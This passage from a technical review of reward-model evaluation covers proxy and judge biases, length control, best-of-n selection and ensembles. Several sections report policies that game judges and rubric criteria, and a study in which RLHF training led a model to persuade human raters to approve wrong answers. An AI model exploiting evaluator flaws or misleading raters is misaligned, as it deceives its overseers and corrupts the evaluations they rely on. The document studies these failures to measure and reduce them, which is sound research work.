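In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model also labelled the proxies' training data. The proxies therefore learned any bias it had, and policies that exploited that bias got credit for it. Such experiments measure the errors a proxy makes in learning from its labels, but not the errors in the labels themselves. A gold model also shares some errors with any proxy built on the same pretrained base.

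In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that some policies gave worthless answers that earned high scores from both the gold judge and another judge on a popular benchmark. The researchers detected this only by reading the answers. OpenAI developed both judges, so the second was not a very independent check.

Ready-made reward models can be poor evaluators even before any optimization. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tested several on a cleaned version of a public preference dataset. On a test of helpfulness, Beaver-7B picked the better answer in only 25 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best model, Starling-34B, was right in 74 to 80 percent of pairs, depending on the test, and agreed reasonably well with human scores. However, GPT-4 decided which labels to keep or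 reverse when the dataset was cleaned, so the test favours reward models that share GPT-4's preferences.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge scores or compares answers according to instructions. Researchers often choose a judge from a different model family than the policy, because judges tend to overrate answers in their own family's style. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) also tested candidate judges on pairs with known labels. The chosen judge was right on 70, 60 and 65 percent of pairs from three datasets, which the paper calls clearly above chance. But two of the samples had only 20 pairs, and random guessing would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time.

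Judges, like reward models, can agree well with people and still be biased. In a simulated example, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gave language-model judges a built-in preference for longer answers, and the usual checks of consistency and agreement missed it. Regressing the difference between judge and human scores on length revealed the bias. For every 9.5 extra words, the judges' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human scores. Because this check compares judges with people, it can't detect bias that they share.

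The instructions given to a judge can determine which policy it prefers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a policy trained on medical questions with a strong verifier. When three frontier models judged its answers by the written criteria, they preferred the trained policy to the starting one on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the starting policy on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

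The usual preference for long answers can't explain the second verdict, because the trained policy wrote the longer ones. But the judges also rated conciseness, which may have made them stricter about length. Even when answers were judged without the criteria, the strong verifier was better to train against than a weak one. Overall quality fell 0.95 points below the starting policy's with the strong verifier and 2.26 points below it with the weak one.

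In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order of the criteria in the judge's prompt changed the top-ranked answer for 21 to 38 percent of prompts, even with the least biased judge. Averaging over several orders reduces this error but has no effect on a judge's preference for longer answers.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

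P(judge prefers the model) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s_L) + ψγ_x)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, s_L is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The term ψγ_x accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. Researchers obtain the length-controlled win rate by setting ΔL to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions.

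For example, suppose the model has no real advantage on any instruction, so that θ + ψγ_x = 0, but its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If φ = 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted win rate is 65 percent. Removing the length term lowers it to 50 percent.

Correcting for length can change rankings substantially. An open model that used best-of-16 won 34.9 percent of raw comparisons, while a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, won 15.8 percent. After the correction, their win rates were 30.0 and 30.2 percent. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between win rates and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07). The correction is also incomplete. Asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose still moved its length-controlled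 win rate between 41.9 and 51.6 percent, compared with 22.9 and 64.3 percent for its raw win rate.

The method assumes that answers should be compared at equal length. If method B's extra 200 words contain an explanation that accounts for its whole 1-point improvement, controlling for length may remove the real point along with the 4 false ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) points out that many requests have no single right length. Someone who asks about a tennis player might want a few sentences or several pages. The paper instead puts a word limit in the prompt and counts any answer over the limit as a loss.

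The regression also assumes that length isn't a proxy for something else that affects quality. Dubois and colleagues tested this with an attack that cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised it to 25.9 percent. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

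A simpler check is to compare only answers of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this when comparing medical models with their unmodified versions. One model won 59.0 percent of all comparisons but only 45.5 percent of those where the answers' lengths were within 20 percent of each other. But for four of the models, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers that similar in length. *reWordBench* (2025) allowed a difference of at most 3 tokens (words or parts of words) and found win rates of 58, 57 and 52 percent for a more robust reward model. Each comparison used 100 to 250 pairs, giving standard errors of 3 to 5 percentage points, so the 52 percent win rate can't be reliably distinguished from 50 percent.

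*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that length control changes the overall win rate but leaves each individual verdict as it was. It therefore can't repair labels used for training or for measuring a reward model's accuracy.

### Whether training teaches models to mislead human raters

A reward model can inherit the weaknesses of human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy trained on such a reward also learns to mislead people. They measured the training reward, human approval and correctness separately.

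In a reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In a programming task, training rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers checked correctness against an answer key that people had prepared without a time limit for the reading task, and against a full test suite for the programming task. They hired 35 raters for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task, and didn't tell them which policy had written an answer. Raters had 3 minutes for each reading question, on a story of about 5,000 tokens, and 10 minutes for each program.

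| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*Results reported by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. The last two columns cover questions that both policies got wrong.*

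Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but a researcher who used approval as the true reward would have reported a clear gain. With the task-specific reward model, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain the change, since raters spent as much or slightly more time on the trained policy's answers than before. In a control, a policy trained on correctness itself became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

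In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for human approval can encourage deception, but argue that faults in the setup inflated the result. The code gave the policy only the first 482 tokens or so of each story. GPT-4o judged that 88.6 percent of the shortened training stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check it. The code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

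Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the simulated part of the reading experiment with the general reward model. Proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and the policy chose the same letter for about 98 percent of its answers. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked the policy to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it was about 50 percent after training.

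The replication doesn't isolate a single cause. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. But even then, accuracy no longer fell as proxy reward rose. The new model or prompts must have prevented that fall, which contradicts the critique's claim that missing text caused all of the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues also tuned several training settings by hand, tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study.

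The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. It said that withholding the story was meant to simulate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers with limited computing power also truncate inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these features of the setup. The team also said it hadn't prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive people, and it still described the behaviour as unintended.

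The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces this behaviour, at least to the extent reported, because a policy that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to persuade. But the raters did approve more wrong answers, and the critique offers no evidence against that measurement. The control, which was trained on correctness, misled people much less. If it used the same shortened inputs, this suggests that the flawed reward contributed to the effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that f can rise during training, and researchers who rely on human raters should measure it before and after training, on questions with known answers.

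### Answer keys and test suites

Answer keys and tests don't favour confident or lengthy prose, but they can miss the same errors as a proxy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two easy tests in training but evaluated programs with full suites, which had 34 tests on average. If they had evaluated with only the two easy tests, programs that passed just those would have counted as correct. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full suite. The starting policy's program passed 58.3 percent and was easier to recognize as wrong.

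Using separate tests for training and evaluation reduces this problem if the evaluation tests cover different mistakes. Answer keys need a different check, because a language model often decides whether an answer matches the key. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that models used this way fail mostly by accepting wrong answers. Researchers can have people check a sample of accepted answers from each policy to see whether f has changed.

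### Choices that favour the new method

An accurate evaluator can still give a biased comparison if researchers also use it to choose what to report. Suppose ten checkpoints (saved copies of a policy) are equally good, and each gold score has an independent standard error of 1 point. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high, while the higher of two such scores will be about 0.6 points too high. So a team that tries ten KL penalties for its new method and two for the baseline can expect the new method to appear about 1 point better even if the methods are identical.

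The remedy is to choose checkpoints and penalty strengths on one set of prompts and report results on another, preferably with a different evaluator. Both methods also need the same tuning budget, because a longer search finds settings that really are better. *BiasReducer* (2026) used the same starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and training schedule for its original and edited reward models. This is a clean comparison at one setting, but that setting may not suit both models equally well. For example, in PPO without score normalization, doubling a reward model's scores halves the relative effect of a given KL penalty.

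A new method's advantage can also depend on whether researchers report the peak or the end of training. On the science task in *Rubric Dropout*, leaving out about half of the criteria at each step gave a peak gold score of 69.8 percent and an average of 57.4 percent between steps 400 and 600. Its advantage over the ordinary training described earlier was 2.3 points at the peak and 7.0 points late in training. But ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored 10 points higher than the new method's late average, so most of the late advantage matters only if developers can't tell when to stop.

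Researchers should report the whole curve, or at least both figures, over the same number of training steps. They should also choose a stopping rule in advance that doesn't use the final evaluator. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports using the final checkpoint for its own method, DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning. This rule treats the three methods alike, though it favours whichever overoptimizes most slowly.

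*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a measure that needs no external judge. The policy writes answers with the scoring criteria in its prompt, and researchers calculate how much less likely the policy would be to produce those answers without the criteria. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the reference judges' score.

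Each of those runs used one random seed. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't include the variation in scores between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison with three seeds per method needs a difference of about 4.5 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. With ten seeds, about 1.9 points is enough. Researchers should treat each training run as one observation, however many prompts they test it on.

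### Adding a second evaluator

A second evaluator is most useful if researchers keep it out of training and selection and have reason to think that its errors differ from the first one's. *BiasReducer* used Claude Sonnet 5 only to assess the final answers, and told it not to reward superficial style. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) had a second judge score the same answers as the first, so any change in verdict had to come from the judge. That paper's new method kept its advantage over two other ways of controlling length, both with the second judge and after length control.

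Adding more judges doesn't remove errors they all share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) makes this point about averaging judges' scores during training, and warns that discarding answers they disagree on may remove cases where only one judge has detected a real problem. A different kind of evidence can help more than another similar judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also tested its medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, which supports the panel's finding of exploitation. But about three quarters of HealthBench's scoring weight also rewards answers for including something, so it is a weaker check on whether longer answers are better.

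## Best-of-n: different scores for the same answers

Best-of-n is the cleanest setting for comparing two reward models because the policy never changes. Researchers can store a few hundred answers to each prompt, label each one right or wrong, and have the old and new reward models rank the same answers. If the new model picks better answers at the same n, the reason can't be a difference in policy training, such as slow training, drift or a lucky seed. The same labelled pool also works for every n up to its size. However, the reward models only score answers that the policy already writes, so the test can't show how they would score the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning may produce.

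Researchers can still change two things: the scores, or the rule that turns scores into a choice.

### The quantile formula

Rank all the answers a policy might give to a prompt by their proxy score, and let u be an answer's quantile, so that an answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99 percent of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the answers at quantile u. The best of n answers lies at or below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the density of the winner's quantile. The average true reward of the winner is therefore

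V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula, as do Khalaf and colleagues. For a given policy, the reward model affects only Q, and n affects only the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹.

For example, suppose a steady proxy has Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.4u, so that 30 percent of its lowest-ranked answers are right and 70 percent of its highest-ranked ones. A flawed proxy has the same curve, except that every answer in its top 1 percent is wrong. The right answers missing from the top are spread evenly over the other 99 percent, which raises Q there by 0.007 and keeps the overall success rate at 50 percent. Then

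steady proxy: V(n) = 0.3 + 0.4 · n/(n + 1)

flawed proxy: V(n) = 0.307 · 0.99ⁿ + 0.4 · n/(n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

At n = 4, the steady proxy succeeds 62 percent of the time and the flawed one 60 percent. At n = 64, the figures are 69 and 37 percent. The top 1 percent of answers supplies 4 percent of the winners at n = 4 and 47 percent at n = 64. The flawed proxy does best at n = 7, and from n = 33 onward it does worse than a random choice. The flaw barely changes ordinary accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, the steady proxy ranks the right one higher 63.3 percent of the time and the flawed proxy 61.9 percent.

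A team that replaced the flawed proxy with the steady one would gain 2 points at n = 4 and 33 points at n = 64. As with the bias towards lists, the team could report the same change as a slightly better reward model or as much less reward hacking. With a frozen policy and an unchanged selection rule, new scores can raise true reward only by ranking the stored answers better somewhere, so it is useful to compare the two Q curves. A curve that is higher across the whole upper half indicates better ranking in general, while a difference only in the last percentile indicates that the new scores fixed a narrow flaw.

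Gui and colleagues also work out what one more answer adds:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra answer matters only if it beats the best of the first n. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the best of the first n falls below quantile u and the extra answer falls above it. This probability is highest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 64 to 65 answers depends mainly on the ranking near the 98.5th percentile. V provably can't have more peaks and troughs than Q, so if true reward really declines as n grows, the reward model must rank some worse answers above better ones.

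The absence of a decline proves less than a decline does, because a flaw that affects few answers has little effect on V(n) when n is small. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, a flaw confined to the top share δ of answers changes V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For example, a flaw in the top 0.1 percent can lower V(n) by at most about 0.03 at n = 32.

### Which errors cause a decline

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues study a score equal to a bounded true reward plus an independent error. A very high score can come from a good answer or a large error, and the distribution of errors determines which is more likely.

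Suppose half of the answers are right, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The table shows the chance that an answer is right, given its score, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

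*Calculated with Bayes' rule. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.*

When errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a very high score almost guarantees a right answer, and best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, so each further point of error is less likely by the same factor. Above a score of 1, a higher score therefore doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, and best-of-n levels off at 73 percent. With heavy tails, huge errors are common enough that one point of true reward hardly affects which answer scores highest. The success rate of best-of-n then peaks, at n = 11 in this case according to Gui and colleagues, and falls back towards the overall average of 50 percent.

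A higher correlation between proxy and true reward delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated pools of 512 answers with true rewards between −1.73 and 1.73. When the errors were very heavy-tailed, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the loss after the peak from 0.50 to 0.30. When the errors had only slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, no decline appeared by n = 512, although the theory implies one at some larger n. So if the decline disappears from a team's test range, the team may have made its reward model more accurate overall without changing the kind of error it makes.

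Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than choosing at random if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose right answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The reward model ranks 67 percent of right-wrong pairs correctly, but an answer with a score of 5 has only a 1.5 percent chance of being right. In one simulation with errors of this kind, best-of-512 did worse than choosing at random. In another, true reward fell after n = 32 even though the proxy ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. The earlier result that accuracy determines the degree of exploitation depends on good and bad answers having equally noisy scores.

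### Declines in real reward models

Gui and colleagues checked how common such failures are using the stored answers from PPE, which has 32 answers to each prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations. Their tail statistic is the success rate of the four top-ranked answers minus the success rate of all 32. It was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

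The six reward models judged code poorly overall, preferring a right program to a wrong one only 39 to 54 percent of the time. For four of them, the best n was 1, so any selection made the results worse. Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a clear rise and fall, peaking at n = 2 and losing 5.9 points by n = 32. These failures look more like those of inaccurate reward models than those of accurate ones with a hidden flaw among the highest-scoring answers.

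That may be why the tail statistic had little advantage over ordinary pairwise accuracy. Gui and colleagues used each measure to predict where a limit on n, chosen on half of the prompts, would improve results on the other half. The tail statistic had an AUC of 0.983 and pairwise accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. With only nine positives among the 130 tests, that difference could easily be chance. Pools of 32 answers also give little information about the top 1 percent, where the two measures should differ most.

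Limiting n raised success by 9.2 points on average for the six failing combinations, without improving any reward model. Much of the gain came from setting the limit to n = 1, which takes an answer at random and so doesn't use the reward model at all.

The failures also depended on which policy wrote the programs. When Eurus-RM-7B ranked Llama-3-8B's programs, the top-ranked ones were 13.0 points better than that policy's average. When it ranked Claude 3 Haiku's, they were 12.7 points worse. The other five reward models also did well on some policies' programs and badly on others', so a repair that works on one policy's answers may not help with another's. Across all six, the wrong programs ranked near the top tended to be longer than other wrong programs, by about 13 percent, and were more likely to be valid Python and to include documentation.

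In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues stored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and changed only what the reward model received as input. When the Tulu-3 reward model received both question and answer, true reward did not fall significantly by n = 256. When it received the answer alone, success peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points. The significant decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat layout and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the decline probably came from the unusual layout of the answer-only input rather than from the missing question.

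### A penalty that may be the better scorer

Yu and colleagues, whose results on best-of-n appeared at the start, propose a method called caution that lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using answers that the policy wrote to GSM8K training problems. The network should predict familiar kinds of answer well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its squared prediction error, α, becomes a penalty:

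cautious score = r(x, y) − λ·α(x, y)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest cautious score. Yu and colleagues describe this as protection against reward hacking, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers. They also tested the penalty alone, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error.

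| Scoring rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

*Percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512 (Yu and colleagues).*

The penalty alone beat the combination on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics problems, and on BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks. On all three datasets, it also did better than the reward model at its best n. The penalty must therefore carry information about which answers are correct, because when used alone it has no reward model errors to cancel. This means it can replace the reward model as a scorer as well as guard against its errors.

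Yu and colleagues' theory of their method doesn't predict this result. In their simplified setting, all of the reward model's errors come from features that don't affect true reward, and the penalty measures only those features. Every answer has an equally likely counterpart with the same penalty and the opposite true reward, so choosing by the penalty alone would do no better than choosing at random.

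A control experiment on GSM8K helps to distinguish the two effects. Yu and colleagues trained a second predictor to match the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation. When its penalty had 80 percent of the weight, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2 to 74.9 percent, but the best accuracy at any n fell from 78.9 to 78.1 percent. A weaker or noisier version of the same score could have this effect, because it would reduce the pressure on the reward model without ranking answers better. At the same weight, the original penalty raised both figures, to 81.0 and 82.1 percent.

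The useful information in the penalty may simply be whether an answer follows the required format. The prompt asked for the final number on a marked line. In one case Yu and colleagues describe, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer without that line first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. They also explain that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters out the ones that ignore it.

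A format filter can raise measured accuracy considerably without any ability to judge mathematics. If 70 percent of answers contain the right number and 80 percent follow the format, independently of each other, a grader that requires both will pass 56 percent of random answers. Always picking a correctly formatted answer raises the score to 70 percent. Format may also explain the reward model's 1.7 percent on BigBench-Hard. Many of its questions have only a few possible answers, so random guessing should score higher than that. The reward model was probably selecting answers from which the grader couldn't extract a result.

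Several simple baselines, run on the same stored answers, could separate these explanations.

- **Format filter:** discard the answers that break the required format, then let the original reward model choose. If this matches the combined score, the gain came from format.
- **Majority vote:** return the most common final answer, without using a reward model. The penalty's predictor learned from the policy's own answers, so it may favour typical answers, which are often correct. If majority vote matches the penalty alone, the penalty may be measuring little more than typicality.
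- **Shortest answer:** choose the shortest answer in the right format. If this does as well, the penalty may work mainly by rejecting wordy answers.

Yu and colleagues also ran three other baselines on GSM8K, but all three select by the reward model's score, so they can't be used to settle this question. Under the definitions used here, the cautious score is a better reward model on these datasets because it selects better from the same answers. It remains open whether it also corrects the reward model's errors on unusual answers, as its name suggests, until someone shows that the penalty improves selection beyond what a format filter does.

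### Keeping the scores and changing the choice

The other option is to leave the ranking alone and rely less on its very top. The quantile formula covers this case if a general weight w(u), with an average of 1, replaces n·uⁿ⁻¹:

V = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · w(u) du

A new selection rule changes w but not Q, so any gain comes from less exploitation rather than a better reward model.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary best-of-n becomes risky as n grows. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the policy, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most ε√n. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.4 at n = 64. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that on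 some problems the loss does grow at about this rate.

Their alternative, pessimistic selection, gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, (score − c) / b)

where b sets how cautious the rule is and c is a cutoff chosen so that the weights average 1. The rule first uses a batch of answers to estimate c. It then goes through answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. Drawing more answers makes this procedure more exact but, once n is large enough, hardly increases the pressure on the reward model, which depends on b.

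Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues study, picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(κ·score). At κ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as κ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Applying these rules to the steady and flawed proxies, with quantiles as scores, gives the following success rates.

| Selection rule | Steady proxy | Flawed proxy |
|---|---|---|
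| Best of 4 | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Best of 64 | 69.4% | 36.6% |
| Pessimistic (b = 0.02) | 67.3% | 61.2% |
| Soft (κ = 10) | 66.0% | 60.0% |

*Calculated from the quantile formula. The pessimistic and soft figures assume a very large number of candidates.*

At b = 0.02, pessimistic selection draws only on the top 20 percent of answers and makes each at most ten times as likely as before. Compared with best-of-64, it gains 24.6 points with the flawed proxy and loses 2.1 points with the steady one. Pessimistic selection and the proxy repair therefore have a negative interaction, which a factorial experiment can reveal. It arises because the repair makes the top 1 percent of answers worth choosing, while pessimistic selection cuts that group's share of the winners from 47 to about 10 percent. As a result, the repair adds 32.8 points under best-of-64 but only 6.1 under pessimistic selection.

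Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared both rules using up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On GSM8K with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the starting policy, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9 percent, a gain about as large as its margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and pessimistic selection by 12.4 percent. Pessimistic selection therefore had its largest advantage over best-of-n when the reward model was bad, but there it did little better than choosing an answer at random.

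The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues report that rule's result at its best value of b but keep n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. A fairer comparison would also use the best n. Yu and colleagues point out that pessimistic selection struggles to beat best-of-n when n is well chosen.

Khalaf and colleagues found much the same for soft selection. They trained small proxies on preferences from a gold reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, soft selection with a well-chosen κ reached the same peak and then stayed almost level. When selecting by the proxy's score lowered the true reward from the start, the best setting was κ = 0, which selects at random. Their method for choosing κ requires a sample of answers with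 true rewards, and it looks for the point at which score and true reward are no longer correlated among the answers being selected. They could have used the same sample to find the best n. In these runs, soft selection therefore mainly protected against choosing too large an n, and it didn't raise the best attainable result.

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee a loss smaller than ¼·√(C·ε²) on every problem. The loss is measured against a better policy, C describes how far that policy's answers are from the starting policy's usual ones, and ε is the reward model's error. For a given C, only a more accurate reward model lowers this limit. The best guarantee for ordinary best-of-n improves more slowly as the error falls, roughly in proportion to ε^(2/3). Halving the error therefore halves the guaranteed loss under pessimistic selection but reduces it by only about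 37 percent under best-of-n, so the value of a better reward model depends partly on the selection rule.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of remedy in best-of-n selection for robot control. A frozen policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with planted errors scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers then rescored the chosen sequences in the simulator without the errors. In one task, placing an apple on a plate, the faulty score of the chosen sequences kept rising from n = 5 to n = 50 while their error-free score fell.

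At n = 75, soft selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it responded too strongly. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so each difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the episodes are independent. The researchers also picked the best of several settings. Ordinary best-of-75 with the error-free simulator achieved only 49.8 percent, so soft selection may have helped for some reason other than avoiding the planted errors. One possible reason is that even the error-free score covers only the next five steps.

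Changing the scores gave equally mixed results. Khattar and colleagues adjusted the relative weights of safety and progress for each type of error. With an over-responsive arm, combining this with soft selection raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 on one group of tasks near people. Across the tasks not used to fit the weights, the improvement was only 1.6 points, and with an under-responsive arm the results got worse.

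A robot's choices also change the situations it meets later, so we soon can't compare runs with different n on the same candidates. For one type of error, Khattar and colleagues avoided this problem by saving 75 candidates at each decision and applying the selection rule to the first n of them. They considered only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe and chose the one with the best progress score. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions at n = 5 and in 161 at n = 75. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions couldn't have removed these movements, because the simulator had predicted they were safe.

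## Ensembles and debiased reward models

Early stopping and soft selection don't change a reward model's scores. An ensemble replaces them with a combination of several models' scores, and debiasing means retraining the model to stop rewarding an unwanted feature such as length. Papers usually present both methods as cures for reward hacking, but the new scores may also rank ordinary answers better, as with the ensemble team in the opening example.

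### Combining the scores of several models

Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k that k reward models give an answer:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty = mean − λ · (variance of r₁, …, r_k)

where λ is the price of disagreement between the models. An invented example with five models shows how the rules differ.

| Answer | Scores | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
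|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Exploits one model | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Exploits all five | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Taking the mean of the five models' scores ranks the answer that exploits one model above the good answer, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance ranks it below. All three rules give the highest rank to the answer that exploits all five models.

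Averaging works by cancelling errors that the models don't share. Suppose each score is the true reward plus a normally distributed error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

σ² · [1/k + (1 − 1/k) · ρ]

In the earlier case, true reward and error both have a variance of 1, so accuracy is 75 percent and half of any proxy gain is real. Averaging five models with independent errors raises accuracy to 87 percent and the real share of the gain to 83 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy rises only to 79 percent, and adding more models can't raise it much above 80 percent. In this setting, averaging reduces exploitation by making the score more accurate, so the reduction in reward hacking is not separate from the improvement in the reward model.

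The minimum cancels less of this ordinary noise than the mean does. The lowest of five independent errors has a variance of about 0.45, compared with 0.2 for their average, which gives the minimum an accuracy of about 81 percent. The minimum should therefore do better than the mean only if individual models sometimes badly overrate an answer.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. Since Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, one model might score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the other models. The minimum would then always be that model's score, and the other models would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

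### What caution adds to averaging

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each on preferences from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. All five used the same data, but in different orders and with different initial parameters in the final scoring layer. In one version, they reversed 25 percent of the labels, because human labelers disagree at about that rate.

They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Choosing answers by the minimum of the five models' scores, or by the mean with a penalty for variance between them, showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise. Choosing by the mean alone led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. All five models had learned from the same wrong labels, so they may have shared some errors.

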